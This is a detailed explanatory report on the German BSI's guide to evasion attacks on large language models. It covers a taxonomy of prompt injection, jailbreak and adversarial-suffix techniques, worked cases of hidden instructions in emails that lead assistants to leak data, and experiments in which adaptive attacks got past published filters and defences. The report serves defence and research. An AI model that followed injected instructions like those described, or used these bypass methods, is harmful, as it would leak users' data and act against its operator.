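# The German BSI's 2025 guide to evasion attacks on large language models

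## What the BSI published and what it counts as an evasion attack

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's cyber security agency. It has run a centre of excellence for artificial intelligence since 2019. According to the BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the centre coordinates work on test criteria for AI systems and is the federal government's central point of contact on AI.

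In November 2025 the agency published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, a guide to protecting systems built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce output from the text they receive. An evasion attack, as the BSI now uses the term, is an input that someone gives an LLM while it is in use to make it behave against its operator's intentions. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the model, not access to the training data or the servers.

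### The guide, its readers and its method

*BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (Hussain), a post on the company ayedo's blog, links to a BSI notice with the date 10 November 2025 in its URL. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reported the publication four days later and quoted from the announcement. Besides its main text, the guide has a checklist and use cases that show how operators can build the countermeasures into their own systems. The BSI does not seem to have published a revised edition.

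The BSI wrote the guide for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that have decided to run a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT, though it says other experienced IT users may also benefit. This readership shapes the guide, because someone who takes a finished model from a supplier usually has little say over how the supplier trained it but does control the prompts, filters, data sources, tools and permissions around it. Together with the model, these make up what this report calls the LLM system.

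The guide compiles countermeasures from a wide range of public documents. *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from the German crime prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, reproduces a description of the guide that appears to be the BSI's own. According to that description, the guide's added value lies in how it selects and orders these measures. The compilers also checked that each countermeasure already exists in some tool or software library. This check shows developers that a measure is available, but it doesn't test whether the measure stops attacks.

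The compilers make no claim to completeness and say that the practical value of a measure depends heavily on the individual case. They expect attacks to change as quickly as the models do, so they advise readers to keep up with the field through their own research. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI's statement in the guide that there is "no single bullet proof solution". According to the similarly modest announcement, the measures can make attacks harder or reduce the damage.

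### Why a model can take data for instructions

Older software had a similar weakness, and engineers found a real fix for one version of it. RedTeam Pentesting's slides *Hype(r) Hype(r) Wenn Eingabe und Code eins werden* (2026), whose title refers to input and code becoming one, start with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A careless login page pastes whatever the visitor types into a query, such as one that finds the user whose name is "admin" and whose password is the text entered. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true changes the query so that it no longer requires the right password.

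Prepared statements prevent this. The program first sends the database the query with a placeholder for the visitor's text, then sends the text separately. By then the database's parser has already worked out which words are commands, so whatever the visitor types can only be a value.

An LLM has no such parser. It receives a single sequence containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the text of any document the system fetches. Developers can put markers around the parts, and suppliers can train a model to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are also text, and the model learns only a tendency, with exceptions that an attacker can look for.

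CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, places the problem in a longer history that includes memory errors, where an attacker puts program code into a field meant for data. It considers a memory-safe programming language, which prevents such errors, more effective than scanning inputs for known attack code, as early anti-virus software did. General-purpose LLMs so far have no equivalent of a memory-safe language, so operators have to scan inputs and limit what a manipulated model can do. This largely explains why the BSI offers a catalogue of partial measures rather than a complete fix.

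### The attacks under the label

Hussain notes that the literature usually calls evasion attacks (indirect) prompt injections, jailbreaks or adversarial attacks. These terms overlap and are used loosely, so it helps to define them.

A *prompt injection* places instructions in the model's input to override those of the operator or the user. It is *direct* when the attacker types the instructions into the prompt, and *indirect* when the system reads them in content such as a web page, an email or a code file.

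Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking any AI system that reads it to finish with a recipe for lemon cake. If the summary ends with a recipe, the injection has worked. The recipe is harmless, but the worker didn't ask for it and may not know where it came from. An assistant with permission to send email could receive a much more harmful request in the same way.

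In February 2023, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, published a first report showing that they could steer LLMs by manipulating the data the models access, without the users' knowledge, and so feed false information to people using a chatbot such as Bing Chat. They told OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, but the vendors could not fully fix the flaw. The BSI followed in July with a warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), whose title already included the term "intrinsic vulnerability".

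A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is normally the user. When an email contains injected instructions, however, its reader is a victim, and the request may be an ordinary office task that no safety training would flag, such as forwarding a document. The request is an attack because it came from the attacker rather than the user.

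Finally, an *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered or computed to push a model's output in a chosen direction. It need not contain anything a person would recognise as an instruction. This is the oldest of the ideas, and the word "evasion" comes from it.

### How "evasion" moved from images to language

The BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study written with specialists from the Fraunhofer institutes AISEC and IAIS and the testing company TÜViT, describes evasion attacks as "specifically crafted inputs that shift the model's output". The study distinguishes them from poisoning and backdoor attacks, which plant a weakness in the model, and from privacy attacks, which extract information from it. Most of the study deals with image processing because most of the research did.

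One method it mentions, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, shows what the term meant in that setting. Take an image x with the correct label y, and let L(x, y) measure how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the error, and then moves each pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

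If ε, the limit on how much the image can change, is small enough, a person sees the same picture, but the model may give a different answer. DFN's *KI in der IT-Sicherheit* (2025), slides from a meeting of the German research network, gives the examples of misread traffic signs and a panda classified as a gibbon. The term "evasion" fits these cases well because each input has a right answer, and a small change lets the input avoid being classified correctly.

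In April 2023 the BSI published *AI security concerns in a nutshell*, a short introduction for developers to the most relevant attacks on machine learning systems and the defences against them. The BSI was also beginning to treat language models as a separate concern. In a written statement to the German parliament, it named three kinds of attack on them: "hidden" inputs with manipulative intent, the poisoning of training or feedback data, and the extraction of confidential information. These nearly match the families in the 2022 study, but the BSI replaced "evasion" with a category that combined adversarial attacks and indirect prompt injections. The 2025 guide calls this category evasion again and adds jailbreaks to it.

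The BSI had also begun to organise its advice by countermeasure. When Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) revised the agency's report on generative AI, they moved the countermeasures for LLMs into a single chapter because some of them address several risks at once. The same reasoning supports the broad label "evasion attack". Prompt injections, jailbreaks and adversarial strings all enter through the input while the system is running, so an operator encounters them at the same few points and can often use the same measures against them. The label also links attacks on LLMs to a decade of work on image models. DFN holds that the attack methods carry over to LLMs, but it is less clear that the defences do. The 2022 study warned that adapting techniques to other kinds of data is "a challenging task", and DFN concludes that the image defences, which include training on adversarial images and adding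 noise, leave the underlying weakness in place.

Other authors define evasion attacks more narrowly. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats jailbreaks, prompt injections and evasion attacks on LLMs as separate types, with eight examples of each of the last two. It uses "evasion" in close to its original sense, where the attacker crafts an input to get past detection or classification, for instance by altering a few words so that a filter misjudges a text. By this definition the lemon cake email is not an evasion attack, because nobody has disguised anything and no classifier has made a mistake.

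A model that refuses 99 of 100 jailbreaks has shown that it recognises forbidden requests, but it may still obey a polite, harmless-looking instruction in somebody else's email. Readers who see a claim that a measure "works against evasion attacks" therefore need to know which attacks it covers.

### The six parameters of an attack

Deutscher Präventionstag lists the six parameters by which the BSI sorts evasion attacks: the attacker's objective, the mechanism, the presence and type of obfuscation, the entry point into the LLM system, the component under attack, and the attacker's position. Much of the detail below comes from Hussain's summary.

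An attacker may aim to generate malicious content, extract sensitive data or disrupt the system. Attack mechanisms fall mainly into those that use coherent text, which reads as correct language, and those that use incoherent text, which means nothing to a person. Hussain lists the following types, given here with a general explanation of each.

| Mechanism | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Naive attack | Adds another instruction and relies on the model to follow it |
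| Coherent | Context-ignoring attack | Tells the model to disregard what came before |
| Coherent | Role play | Gives the model a character to whom the usual rules supposedly do not apply |
| Coherent | Multi-turn manipulation | Approaches the goal over several messages, each fairly innocent by itself |
| Incoherent | Escape characters | Inserts special characters, such as line breaks, so that the model takes the earlier text as finished |
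| Incoherent | Obfuscation | Encodes the instruction, for example in Base64, which rewrites data as a run of letters, digits and a few symbols |
| Incoherent | Adversarial suffix | Appends a string that looks random but that the attacker has constructed to shift the output |

The adversarial suffix is most similar to the doctored panda, because the attacker searches for characters that push the output, much as the older method alters pixels. Base64 is less similar, because a model that can decode the text receives an ordinary instruction. The encoding hides the message from a filter or a human reader, so one could equally count it under concealment, the third parameter.

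Under that heading Hussain describes "attack steganography", which means hiding instructions where people will not look: in text with an invisible font colour, in metadata or log entries, or in files inside a ZIP or RAR archive. The entry points include the user's prompt, the user's data, logs and any database the system can reach. Logs are easy to overlook, but if an assistant reads a log to diagnose a fault, anyone whose actions are recorded there can use it to give the assistant instructions.

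An attack can target parts of an LLM system other than the model, such as filters, data stores and tools. An attacker may have to get a text past a guardrail, a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs, before the text can affect the model.

Position means what the attacker can see and reach. Some jailbreaks require access to the model's inner workings, while others require only the ability to send it questions and read the replies. In its 2022 study, the BSI had already rated a system that allows a single query as low risk and one that allows unlimited queries as high risk, because most of the attacks it reviewed need many attempts. This scale is a poor guide to indirect injections, because an attacker who hides instructions in an email sends no queries to the victim's assistant and can test the attack beforehand on a private account with the same product.

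In these terms, the lemon cake email has a trivial objective, a coherent mechanism and no concealment. It enters through the user's data and targets the model, and its author is an outsider with no account on the system. If the attacker wrote the sentence in white text on a white background, a careful reader of the inbox would miss it. If the attacker put it in a shared database instead, it might reach every colleague who uses the assistant. Attackers can combine these features in many ways, and the BSI gives this flexibility as its reason for concentrating on countermeasures.

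## The countermeasures the guide recommends and how each is meant to work

Hussain arranges the BSI's countermeasures on four levels: the model and the system directly around it, data and execution, interaction with the outside world, and organisation. On the first level, filters, prompts and training are meant to keep the model from following an attacker's text. Sandboxes, permissions and design patterns limit the damage if it does. The organisational measures help people notice an attack and respond to it.

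### Filters, prompts and training

The BSI recommends guardrails on both the model's input and its output. An input filter might look for known jailbreak phrases, blocks of Base64 or text in an invisible colour. An output filter checks the model's response, so it can catch attacks that the input filter missed. For example, an injected instruction might make a chatbot end its answer with an image whose web address contains the user's data. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. A filter that removes images from unknown servers prevents this, however the attacker worded the instruction.

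Many filters are language models, so an attacker has to deceive two models instead of one. This is harder, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that such filters remain heuristic and cannot guarantee stopping every attack. In one of the paper's cases, a furniture retailer's chatbot uses a classifier to decide whether a message is about furniture. The classifier gives one verdict for the whole message, so a customer can get an unrelated request past it by attaching the request to a question about sofas.

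The retailer could instead keep a list of approved requests and run the one closest to the customer's message. To measure closeness, the software turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value near 1 indicates texts with similar content. An attacker can still craft a message with a misleading vector, but gains little if every request on the list is safe to run. However, the chatbot also turns away customers with reasonable questions that nobody foresaw. Other guardrails have a similar trade-off, since a stricter filter usually blocks more harmless messages too.

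The BSI's secure prompt techniques include structured prompts and delimiter-based isolation. Both separate the operator's instructions from the user's data, for instance with XML tags. An operator whose model summarises emails might put a tag before and after each email and tell the model to summarise the text between the tags without following any instructions in it. This should help against naive attacks and attacks that use escape characters.

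Plain markers have two weaknesses. An attacker can write the closing tag into the email so that the rest of the message appears to be outside the marked section, unless the software removes such tags first. Even when the tags are intact, the model may fail to follow them. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* describes an instruction to an LLM as "much more a suggestion".

A stronger version of the technique also trains the model. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes "structured queries", a method from researchers at UC Berkeley. A program in front of the model converts the operator's prompt and the user's data into special formats, and the developers train the model to read those formats. The training can include examples where the data contain an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. In initial tests, the method made some injections much less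 successful, but attackers can still defeat it with "tree-of-attacks", which uses several LLMs to develop a targeted prompt.

Structured queries also require an organisation to fine-tune its model (train it further on a specific dataset). Many of the BSI's readers cannot easily do this, so they have to rely on plain markers and whatever training the supplier has given the model to follow them. Hussain's description of structured prompts doesn't mention special training, so an operator could follow the recommendation using tags alone and get the weaker protection.

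The BSI also lists changes to the model itself, under the heading of model alignment. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to respond correctly. In the notation used earlier for doctored images, with θ for the model's parameters, they look for

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L_θ(x′, y) ]

Here A(x) is the set of altered versions of an input x that the developers can produce, and E is the average over the training examples. The training makes the error L small even for the worst attack in the set, but gives no assurance about attacks outside it. Language also has no obvious equivalent of the small ε that limits changes to an image.

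In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers train the LLM to produce answers that this second model rates highly. This can teach an LLM to refuse dangerous requests, so it mainly addresses jailbreaks and helps much less against injected requests for ordinary office tasks.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that training will stop evasion attacks on language models, because it has not reliably stopped adversarial images from fooling image models. They propose building systems that stay secure even when their model is vulnerable.

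### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that answers questions about a company's databases by writing database queries and Python code. If someone has planted an instruction in a database, the assistant may write code that sends company data to an outside server. In a sandbox with only the necessary connections, the code runs but can't reach that server. The code can still explore the sandbox and put confidential figures into a chart the user asked for.

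Least privilege limits what each component may do. An assistant should have at most the rights of the person using it, and preferably fewer. The principle also applies to individual commands. For example, the standard "find" command on many computers searches for files but can also run code on them, so a developer should give the assistant a tool that only searches.

This rule only partly protects a booking assistant. If the assistant has only the user's own calendar rights, the user cannot trick it into revealing a colleague's appointments. But a hotel can still write "always book this hotel" into its description, and the assistant may then misuse the booking permission it needs for its job. Somebody could also hide instructions in a calendar invitation, but the developer can keep the assistant from reading them by showing it only the free time slots.

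NCC Group recommends changing the model's permissions according to the data it is reading. An assistant might be allowed to send email while working on the user's own notes, but lose that permission when it opens a message from a stranger. Paganini also lists retrieval from trusted sources among the BSI's technical controls. This reduces the number of people who can plant instructions, but it can't be the main defence for an assistant whose job is to read incoming mail.

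### Two design patterns and a short list of actions

On the third level, Hussain names two design patterns, "dual LLM" and "plan-then-execute", which are among the six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse. The patterns follow the principle that once an agent (an LLM that can act through tools) has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. For example, if the model that reads a malicious email has no way to delete files, the email can't make it delete any, however persuasive the wording. The researchers support this with an analysis of how information moves through a system and with ten worked cases, rather than with attack experiments.

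In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of actions before it sees any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read today's calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. If an outsider has sent an invitation that tells the assistant to delete the inbox, the instruction has no effect because deletion isn't in the plan. The invitation can't change the recipient either, but it could still make the assistant send the boss a false schedule, because the plan doesn't fix the text of the email.

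Hussain describes this pattern as breaking a complex task into sub-steps that someone can check, but leaves out that the protection depends on choosing the steps before the assistant reads any untrusted text. If the assistant chooses each step after reading the last result, instructions injected into that result can influence the choice, even when the steps are small.

Fixing the plan early makes an assistant less useful for tasks where the next step depends on what it finds. The database assistant, for example, can no longer decide to run another query after seeing the results of the first. The allowed actions can also be dangerous in combination. If a plan permits searching for files and moving them, an injected instruction could still make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The pattern also doesn't protect against malicious text in the user's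 own request, which the user may have copied from a website.

The dual LLM pattern divides the work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes information between them. If a user wants to send a brochure to the address given in a customer's email, the system works like this:

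1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for the address, without seeing the email.
2. The orchestrator gives the email to the quarantined model, which extracts the address.
3. The orchestrator stores the answer as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
4. The privileged model calls the email tool with that name, and the orchestrator fills in the real address as it makes the call.

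An instruction in the email can take over the quarantined model, but that model can't delete or send anything. The privileged model never reads the instruction. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a different address, so the brochure goes to the wrong person. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting the quarantined model's answer to a format that is harder to misuse, such as a number or a yes or no.

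This design is less suited to tasks that developers cannot divide cleanly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a programming assistant that must not read outside documentation directly. A quarantined model turns the documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. An injected instruction would be unlikely to survive that conversion, but the assistant loses the explanations and examples that programmers find useful.

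The same level includes what the BSI calls Model Action Privilege Minimization (MAPM), which limits the actions a model can trigger to those the use case needs. MAPM is narrower than least privilege, which Hussain describes as covering the model's permissions in general. The most extreme form of MAPM is what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, in which the model only matches a user's request to one of a few prepared actions and never receives the result. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to find a link to the last order or point to the password settings. Instructions in the retrieved data cannot affect the model, but a website menu could provide many of the same functions.

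The BSI also recommends that a system ask the user for explicit confirmation before it acts, as Paganini reports. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French cyber security agency ANSSI and the BSI, similarly recommends human supervision of critical decisions. Confirmation can stop an attack that automatic checks have missed, if the user reads the request carefully and understands it. Someone who has to approve dozens of technical commands will probably start approving them by habit. A manipulated programming assistant might not need approval for the harmful step, because it can add a reference to a malicious software package and leave the user to install the package when the program fails to run.

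### Labels, records and tests

According to Hussain, the countermeasure "Labels and reasoning" in the guide's catalogue means clearly labelling LLM-generated data, for instance with a watermark, and making the data behind the LLM's decisions transparent and traceable. Hussain calls it "Labels and Reasoning of Data and Action" when listing the baseline measures, which suggests that the records should cover what the system did as well as what it wrote.

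Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend something similar under the name "data and action attribution". Their example is a shopping assistant that quotes a customer review for every advantage or drawback it mentions. A reader can check whether each review exists, but the quotations don't show why the assistant left out a competing product.

A manipulated model can give a false account of its own behaviour. *Input threats*, from the international software security community OWASP, cautions that a model's stated chain of thought is only more model output. OWASP therefore recommends an audit trail that the agent cannot alter, which should record each action, its target and whether the system permitted it. For example, a log of the files an assistant opened is better evidence than the assistant's own list of sources.

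Monitoring uses such records while the system is running. OWASP suggests watching for many denied requests, unusual sequences of actions, and sensitive operations that occur after the system retrieves outside content, such as an assistant searching for passwords after reading a stranger's email. An alert may come too late to stop the first theft, but it can prevent another.

In adversarial testing, an organisation attacks its own system to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Testing can reveal specific problems to fix, but it can't prove that the system is secure, because other attacks may still work. The BSI's organisational measures also include staff training and an incident response process, which should settle in advance who can switch off the assistant, withdraw its permissions and find out which data it has disclosed.

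### From risk analysis to a choice of measures

According to Deutscher Präventionstag, the checklist guides developers and IT security officers through the subject step by step and includes the basic countermeasures. Hussain describes a systematic risk analysis as the starting point. An operator first needs to know what the system can read, what it can do and who might want to misuse it. The six parameters of an attack help structure this analysis.

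The operator can then start from the baseline, for which Hussain names three measures: minimising the model's actions; labels and reasoning; and structured prompts. Further measures depend on the use case, the available resources and the risk the organisation is willing to accept. An operator without staff to watch alerts, for example, might do better to remove a dangerous function than to monitor its use.

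An operator can apply simple versions of the three baseline measures without retraining the model. Structured prompts make an attack less likely to work, MAPM limits the attack's effects, and labels and reasoning make the attack easier to detect.

### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose a company's assistant can search an employee's mailbox and send replies. A supplier emails to ask for the delivery address of an order, and the employee tells the assistant to answer using recent emails. The supplier's email also contains white text under the signature, which instructs any AI system to find the company's unpublished price list and include it in the reply.

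In the risk analysis, an outsider wants to extract data through a coherent but concealed instruction in the user's mail. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an attacker could also make this kind of assistant send messages in the employee's name, or hide or delete important emails. The employee has nothing to gain by tricking an assistant that has only the employee's own access, so the company should worry more about incoming email than about what its staff type.

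**Minimising actions.** The assistant needs to search, read and reply, so the company removes its ability to delete, move or forward messages and allows replies only to the sender of the message the employee has selected. Hidden text can then no longer make the assistant delete a warning or write to a colleague asking for a payment. The attacker can still obtain the price list, because the attacker is the sender and the employee asked for a reply to the sender.

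With **structured prompts**, the software marks the supplier's message as data. The model receives only the characters, not their color, so it still reads the instruction hidden in white text. The markers may lead it to ignore the instruction, especially if its provider has trained it to do so. This is the only one of the three baseline measures that could stop the theft even if the employee notices nothing, but the company can't rely on it.

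**Labels and reasoning.** The assistant marks its reply as AI-generated, and the software lists the emails the assistant used. An employee who sees a price list among the sources for a delivery address has good reason to stop the reply. If the assistant sends its replies automatically, the company can only use the list to work out later what happened.

This gap is a strong reason to add user confirmation. The employee expects a reply and would probably be willing to check it, at least on a desktop computer. Listening to a draft on a smartwatch is more of a burden. Even a careful reader could miss data that the model has encoded in non-printing characters, which the screen does not show, so the company can add an output filter that deletes them.

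The simple forms of the two design patterns don't fully prevent the attack. With plan-then-execute, the assistant decides in advance to read the message, search the mailbox and answer the sender. The hidden text can't add another action, but it can still influence the search terms and the content of the reply. With dual LLM, the quarantined model needs both the supplier's message and the search results to write the answer. If the search has returned anything confidential, the hidden instruction can make the model include it.

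The company could go further and apply the strict formatting that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. A quarantined model would read the supplier's message and choose one item from a fixed list, such as the delivery address or an invoice number. Ordinary software would look up that item in a company database and put it into a prepared reply. At worst, the hidden text could cause the reply to contain a different item from the list. The lookup should not be a free search of the mailbox, because older emails could contain hidden instructions too. This design keeps the price list out of reach, but employees have to answer every question the fixed list doesn't cover.

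## What experiments and incidents show about these countermeasures

The BSI ran no attacks of its own to measure how often each of the guide's countermeasures stops one, but other researchers have tested many of these countermeasures or similar ones.

Measured success rates depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. In a fixed test, researchers run a prepared list of malicious texts and count how many work, which shows whether a defence stops known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence or keeps revising the text after each failure, and a test case usually counts as broken once any version works. This can prove that a defence is breakable, but a low attack success rate shows only that one attacker with limited resources usually failed.

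### Twelve defences against a persistent attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the developers' own tests had found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

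| Category in the guide | Defence | Attack | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure prompt techniques | Spotlighting | Indirect injection | Above 95% |
| Secure prompt techniques | Prompt Sandwiching | Indirect injection | Above 95% |
| Secure prompt techniques | RPO | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Model alignment | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Model alignment | StruQ | Injection in the data | Every case tested |
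| Model alignment | Meta-SecAlign | Indirect injection | 96% |
| Guardrails | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Indirect injection | Above 90% each |
| Guardrails | PIGuard | Indirect injection | 71% |
| Closest to guardrails | MELON | Indirect injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Closest to guardrails | Data Sentinel | Injection in the data | Every case tested |

Spotlighting is a form of the delimiter-based isolation that the BSI recommends, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These two defences let through as few as 1% of injections against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles email, bank accounts, Slack messages and travel bookings. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported 2% on the same benchmark. StruQ is Berkeley's "structured queries" method. Data Sentinel and MELON use hidden checks.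 Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text, and MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different task to see whether it makes the same tool calls.

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them with different benchmarks and attacks. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power and, when testing filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who sends one email to a stranger's AI assistant has neither. The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they don't predict how often an ordinary company would suffer a successful attack.

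Human attackers did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

Operators might hope to make up for weak filters by using several. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss an attack is

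0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But three of the four filters in the table are small language models that their developers trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so they probably share blind spots. If their blind spots are identical, the three together still miss 10% of attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for texts in those blind spots. One text that got past the Protect AI filter was a bland note saying that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks a small company receives.

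### A training method that did better

The poor results for training apply to methods that existed in 2025. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by grading each token, or short piece of text, separately. Earlier methods grade a whole answer as good or bad, which works poorly when a model does what the user asked and then also obeys the injection.

During training, the model receives a request and a document with an injection, and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the same request with a clean version of the document. For each token z_t of the answer, the training signal is

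A_t = log π_teacher(z_t | clean input, z_<t) − log π_student(z_t | attacked input, z_<t)

where π is the probability that a model gives to the token, and z_<t stands for the tokens before it. If the teacher gives a token a lower probability than the student does, A_t is negative and the training makes the student less likely to write it. In one example, the user wants an explanation of biodiversity, and an injection asks for an added sentence about winter. The teacher has never seen the injection, so it gives the winter sentence a very low probability while still supporting the explanation.

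The researchers applied several methods to the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B. GRPO, listed in the table, gives each answer a single grade. Utility is the average score on seven benchmarks without attacks.

| Training | Fixed attacks on text tasks | Adaptive attack on text tasks | Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
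| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

The adaptive figures are the share of 1,024 test cases in which at least one of ten attempts worked. The attack, PISmith, trains a separate attacking model against each defence. The drop from 94.0% to 9.0% with almost no loss of utility is a large improvement, but it was measured against one automated attack, and human attackers might find more attacks that work. The advantage over Meta-SecAlign nearly disappears on AgentDojo, where the rates of 4.7% and 5.5% differ by only about seven of 949 cases.

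SecOPD also covers only part of what the BSI calls evasion attacks. It assumes an honest user, so it doesn't address jailbreaks or direct injections. It also needs the surrounding software to mark which text is untrusted. Organisations that run their own models could use the version the researchers have published.

### CaMeL and the price of a fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, instead assumes that an attacker can fool the model. It builds on the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model writes its plan as a Python program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call. Several of CaMeL's creators later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, but CaMeL was not among the twelve defences in that paper.

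*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Injections of the kind that CaMeL is meant to stop never succeeded.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out the two parts of the guarantee. First, untrusted text can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add an action the program doesn't contain. Second, the policies restrict what data may go into an action. In the price list example, a policy could stop the assistant from sending the supplier anything the supplier has no right to read, even if the quarantined model had put it into the reply. Somebody would first have to write that policy and mark the price list as confidential.

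Some attacks fall outside this guarantee. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL, like plan-then-execute, trusts the user's own request. It also doesn't inspect the text the assistant shows to people. If a PDF contains an instruction to forward a file to an outside address, the assistant's summary may repeat the instruction, and an employee may follow it. Information can also leak through side channels. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a program contacts a website, anyone who can read the access log can work out the number by counting the visits.

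Later tests confirm that CaMeL stops most benchmark attacks, but some found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version, but that this version solved only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. With the policies switched off, CaMeL solved 66.7% of the tasks without attacks, and one of 240 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 37.5% of the tasks. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks. Even so, the fixed plan provided nearly all the protection against these particular attacks, and the policies accounted for most of the lost usefulness.

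A fixed plan also makes the assistant less likely to complete its task. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only halfway through the task. Stronger models seem better at anticipating such steps, so the drop in success rate may continue to shrink.

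Companies that connect several agents can lose the guarantee altogether. In one experiment, three agents each ran CaMeL, and the user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent read the database, and the second put the result into a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted input from its user, so it wrote a plan with an extra step and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. A modified version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL.

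Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are also difficult to protect, because the screen's contents are untrusted. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had two models check what was on the screen. The checks had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones without also rejecting harmless pages, and an attack that altered pixels got past them. That attack exploited much the same weakness that led an image model to mistake a panda for a gibbon.

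### Least privilege under test

CaMeL is more elaborate than anything in the BSI's baseline. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, is closer to least privilege and to the BSI's MAPM. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack designed to get past Progent, and it succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. This is encouraging, because adaptive attacks had sharply raised the success rates against filters and prompts. But the researchers tried only one attack template, by hand, on a weak model, and they warn that most evidence for system designs still comes from fixed attacks.

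### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Model developers also run such tests. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than the company's current models. In coding tasks, adaptive indirect injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

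P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

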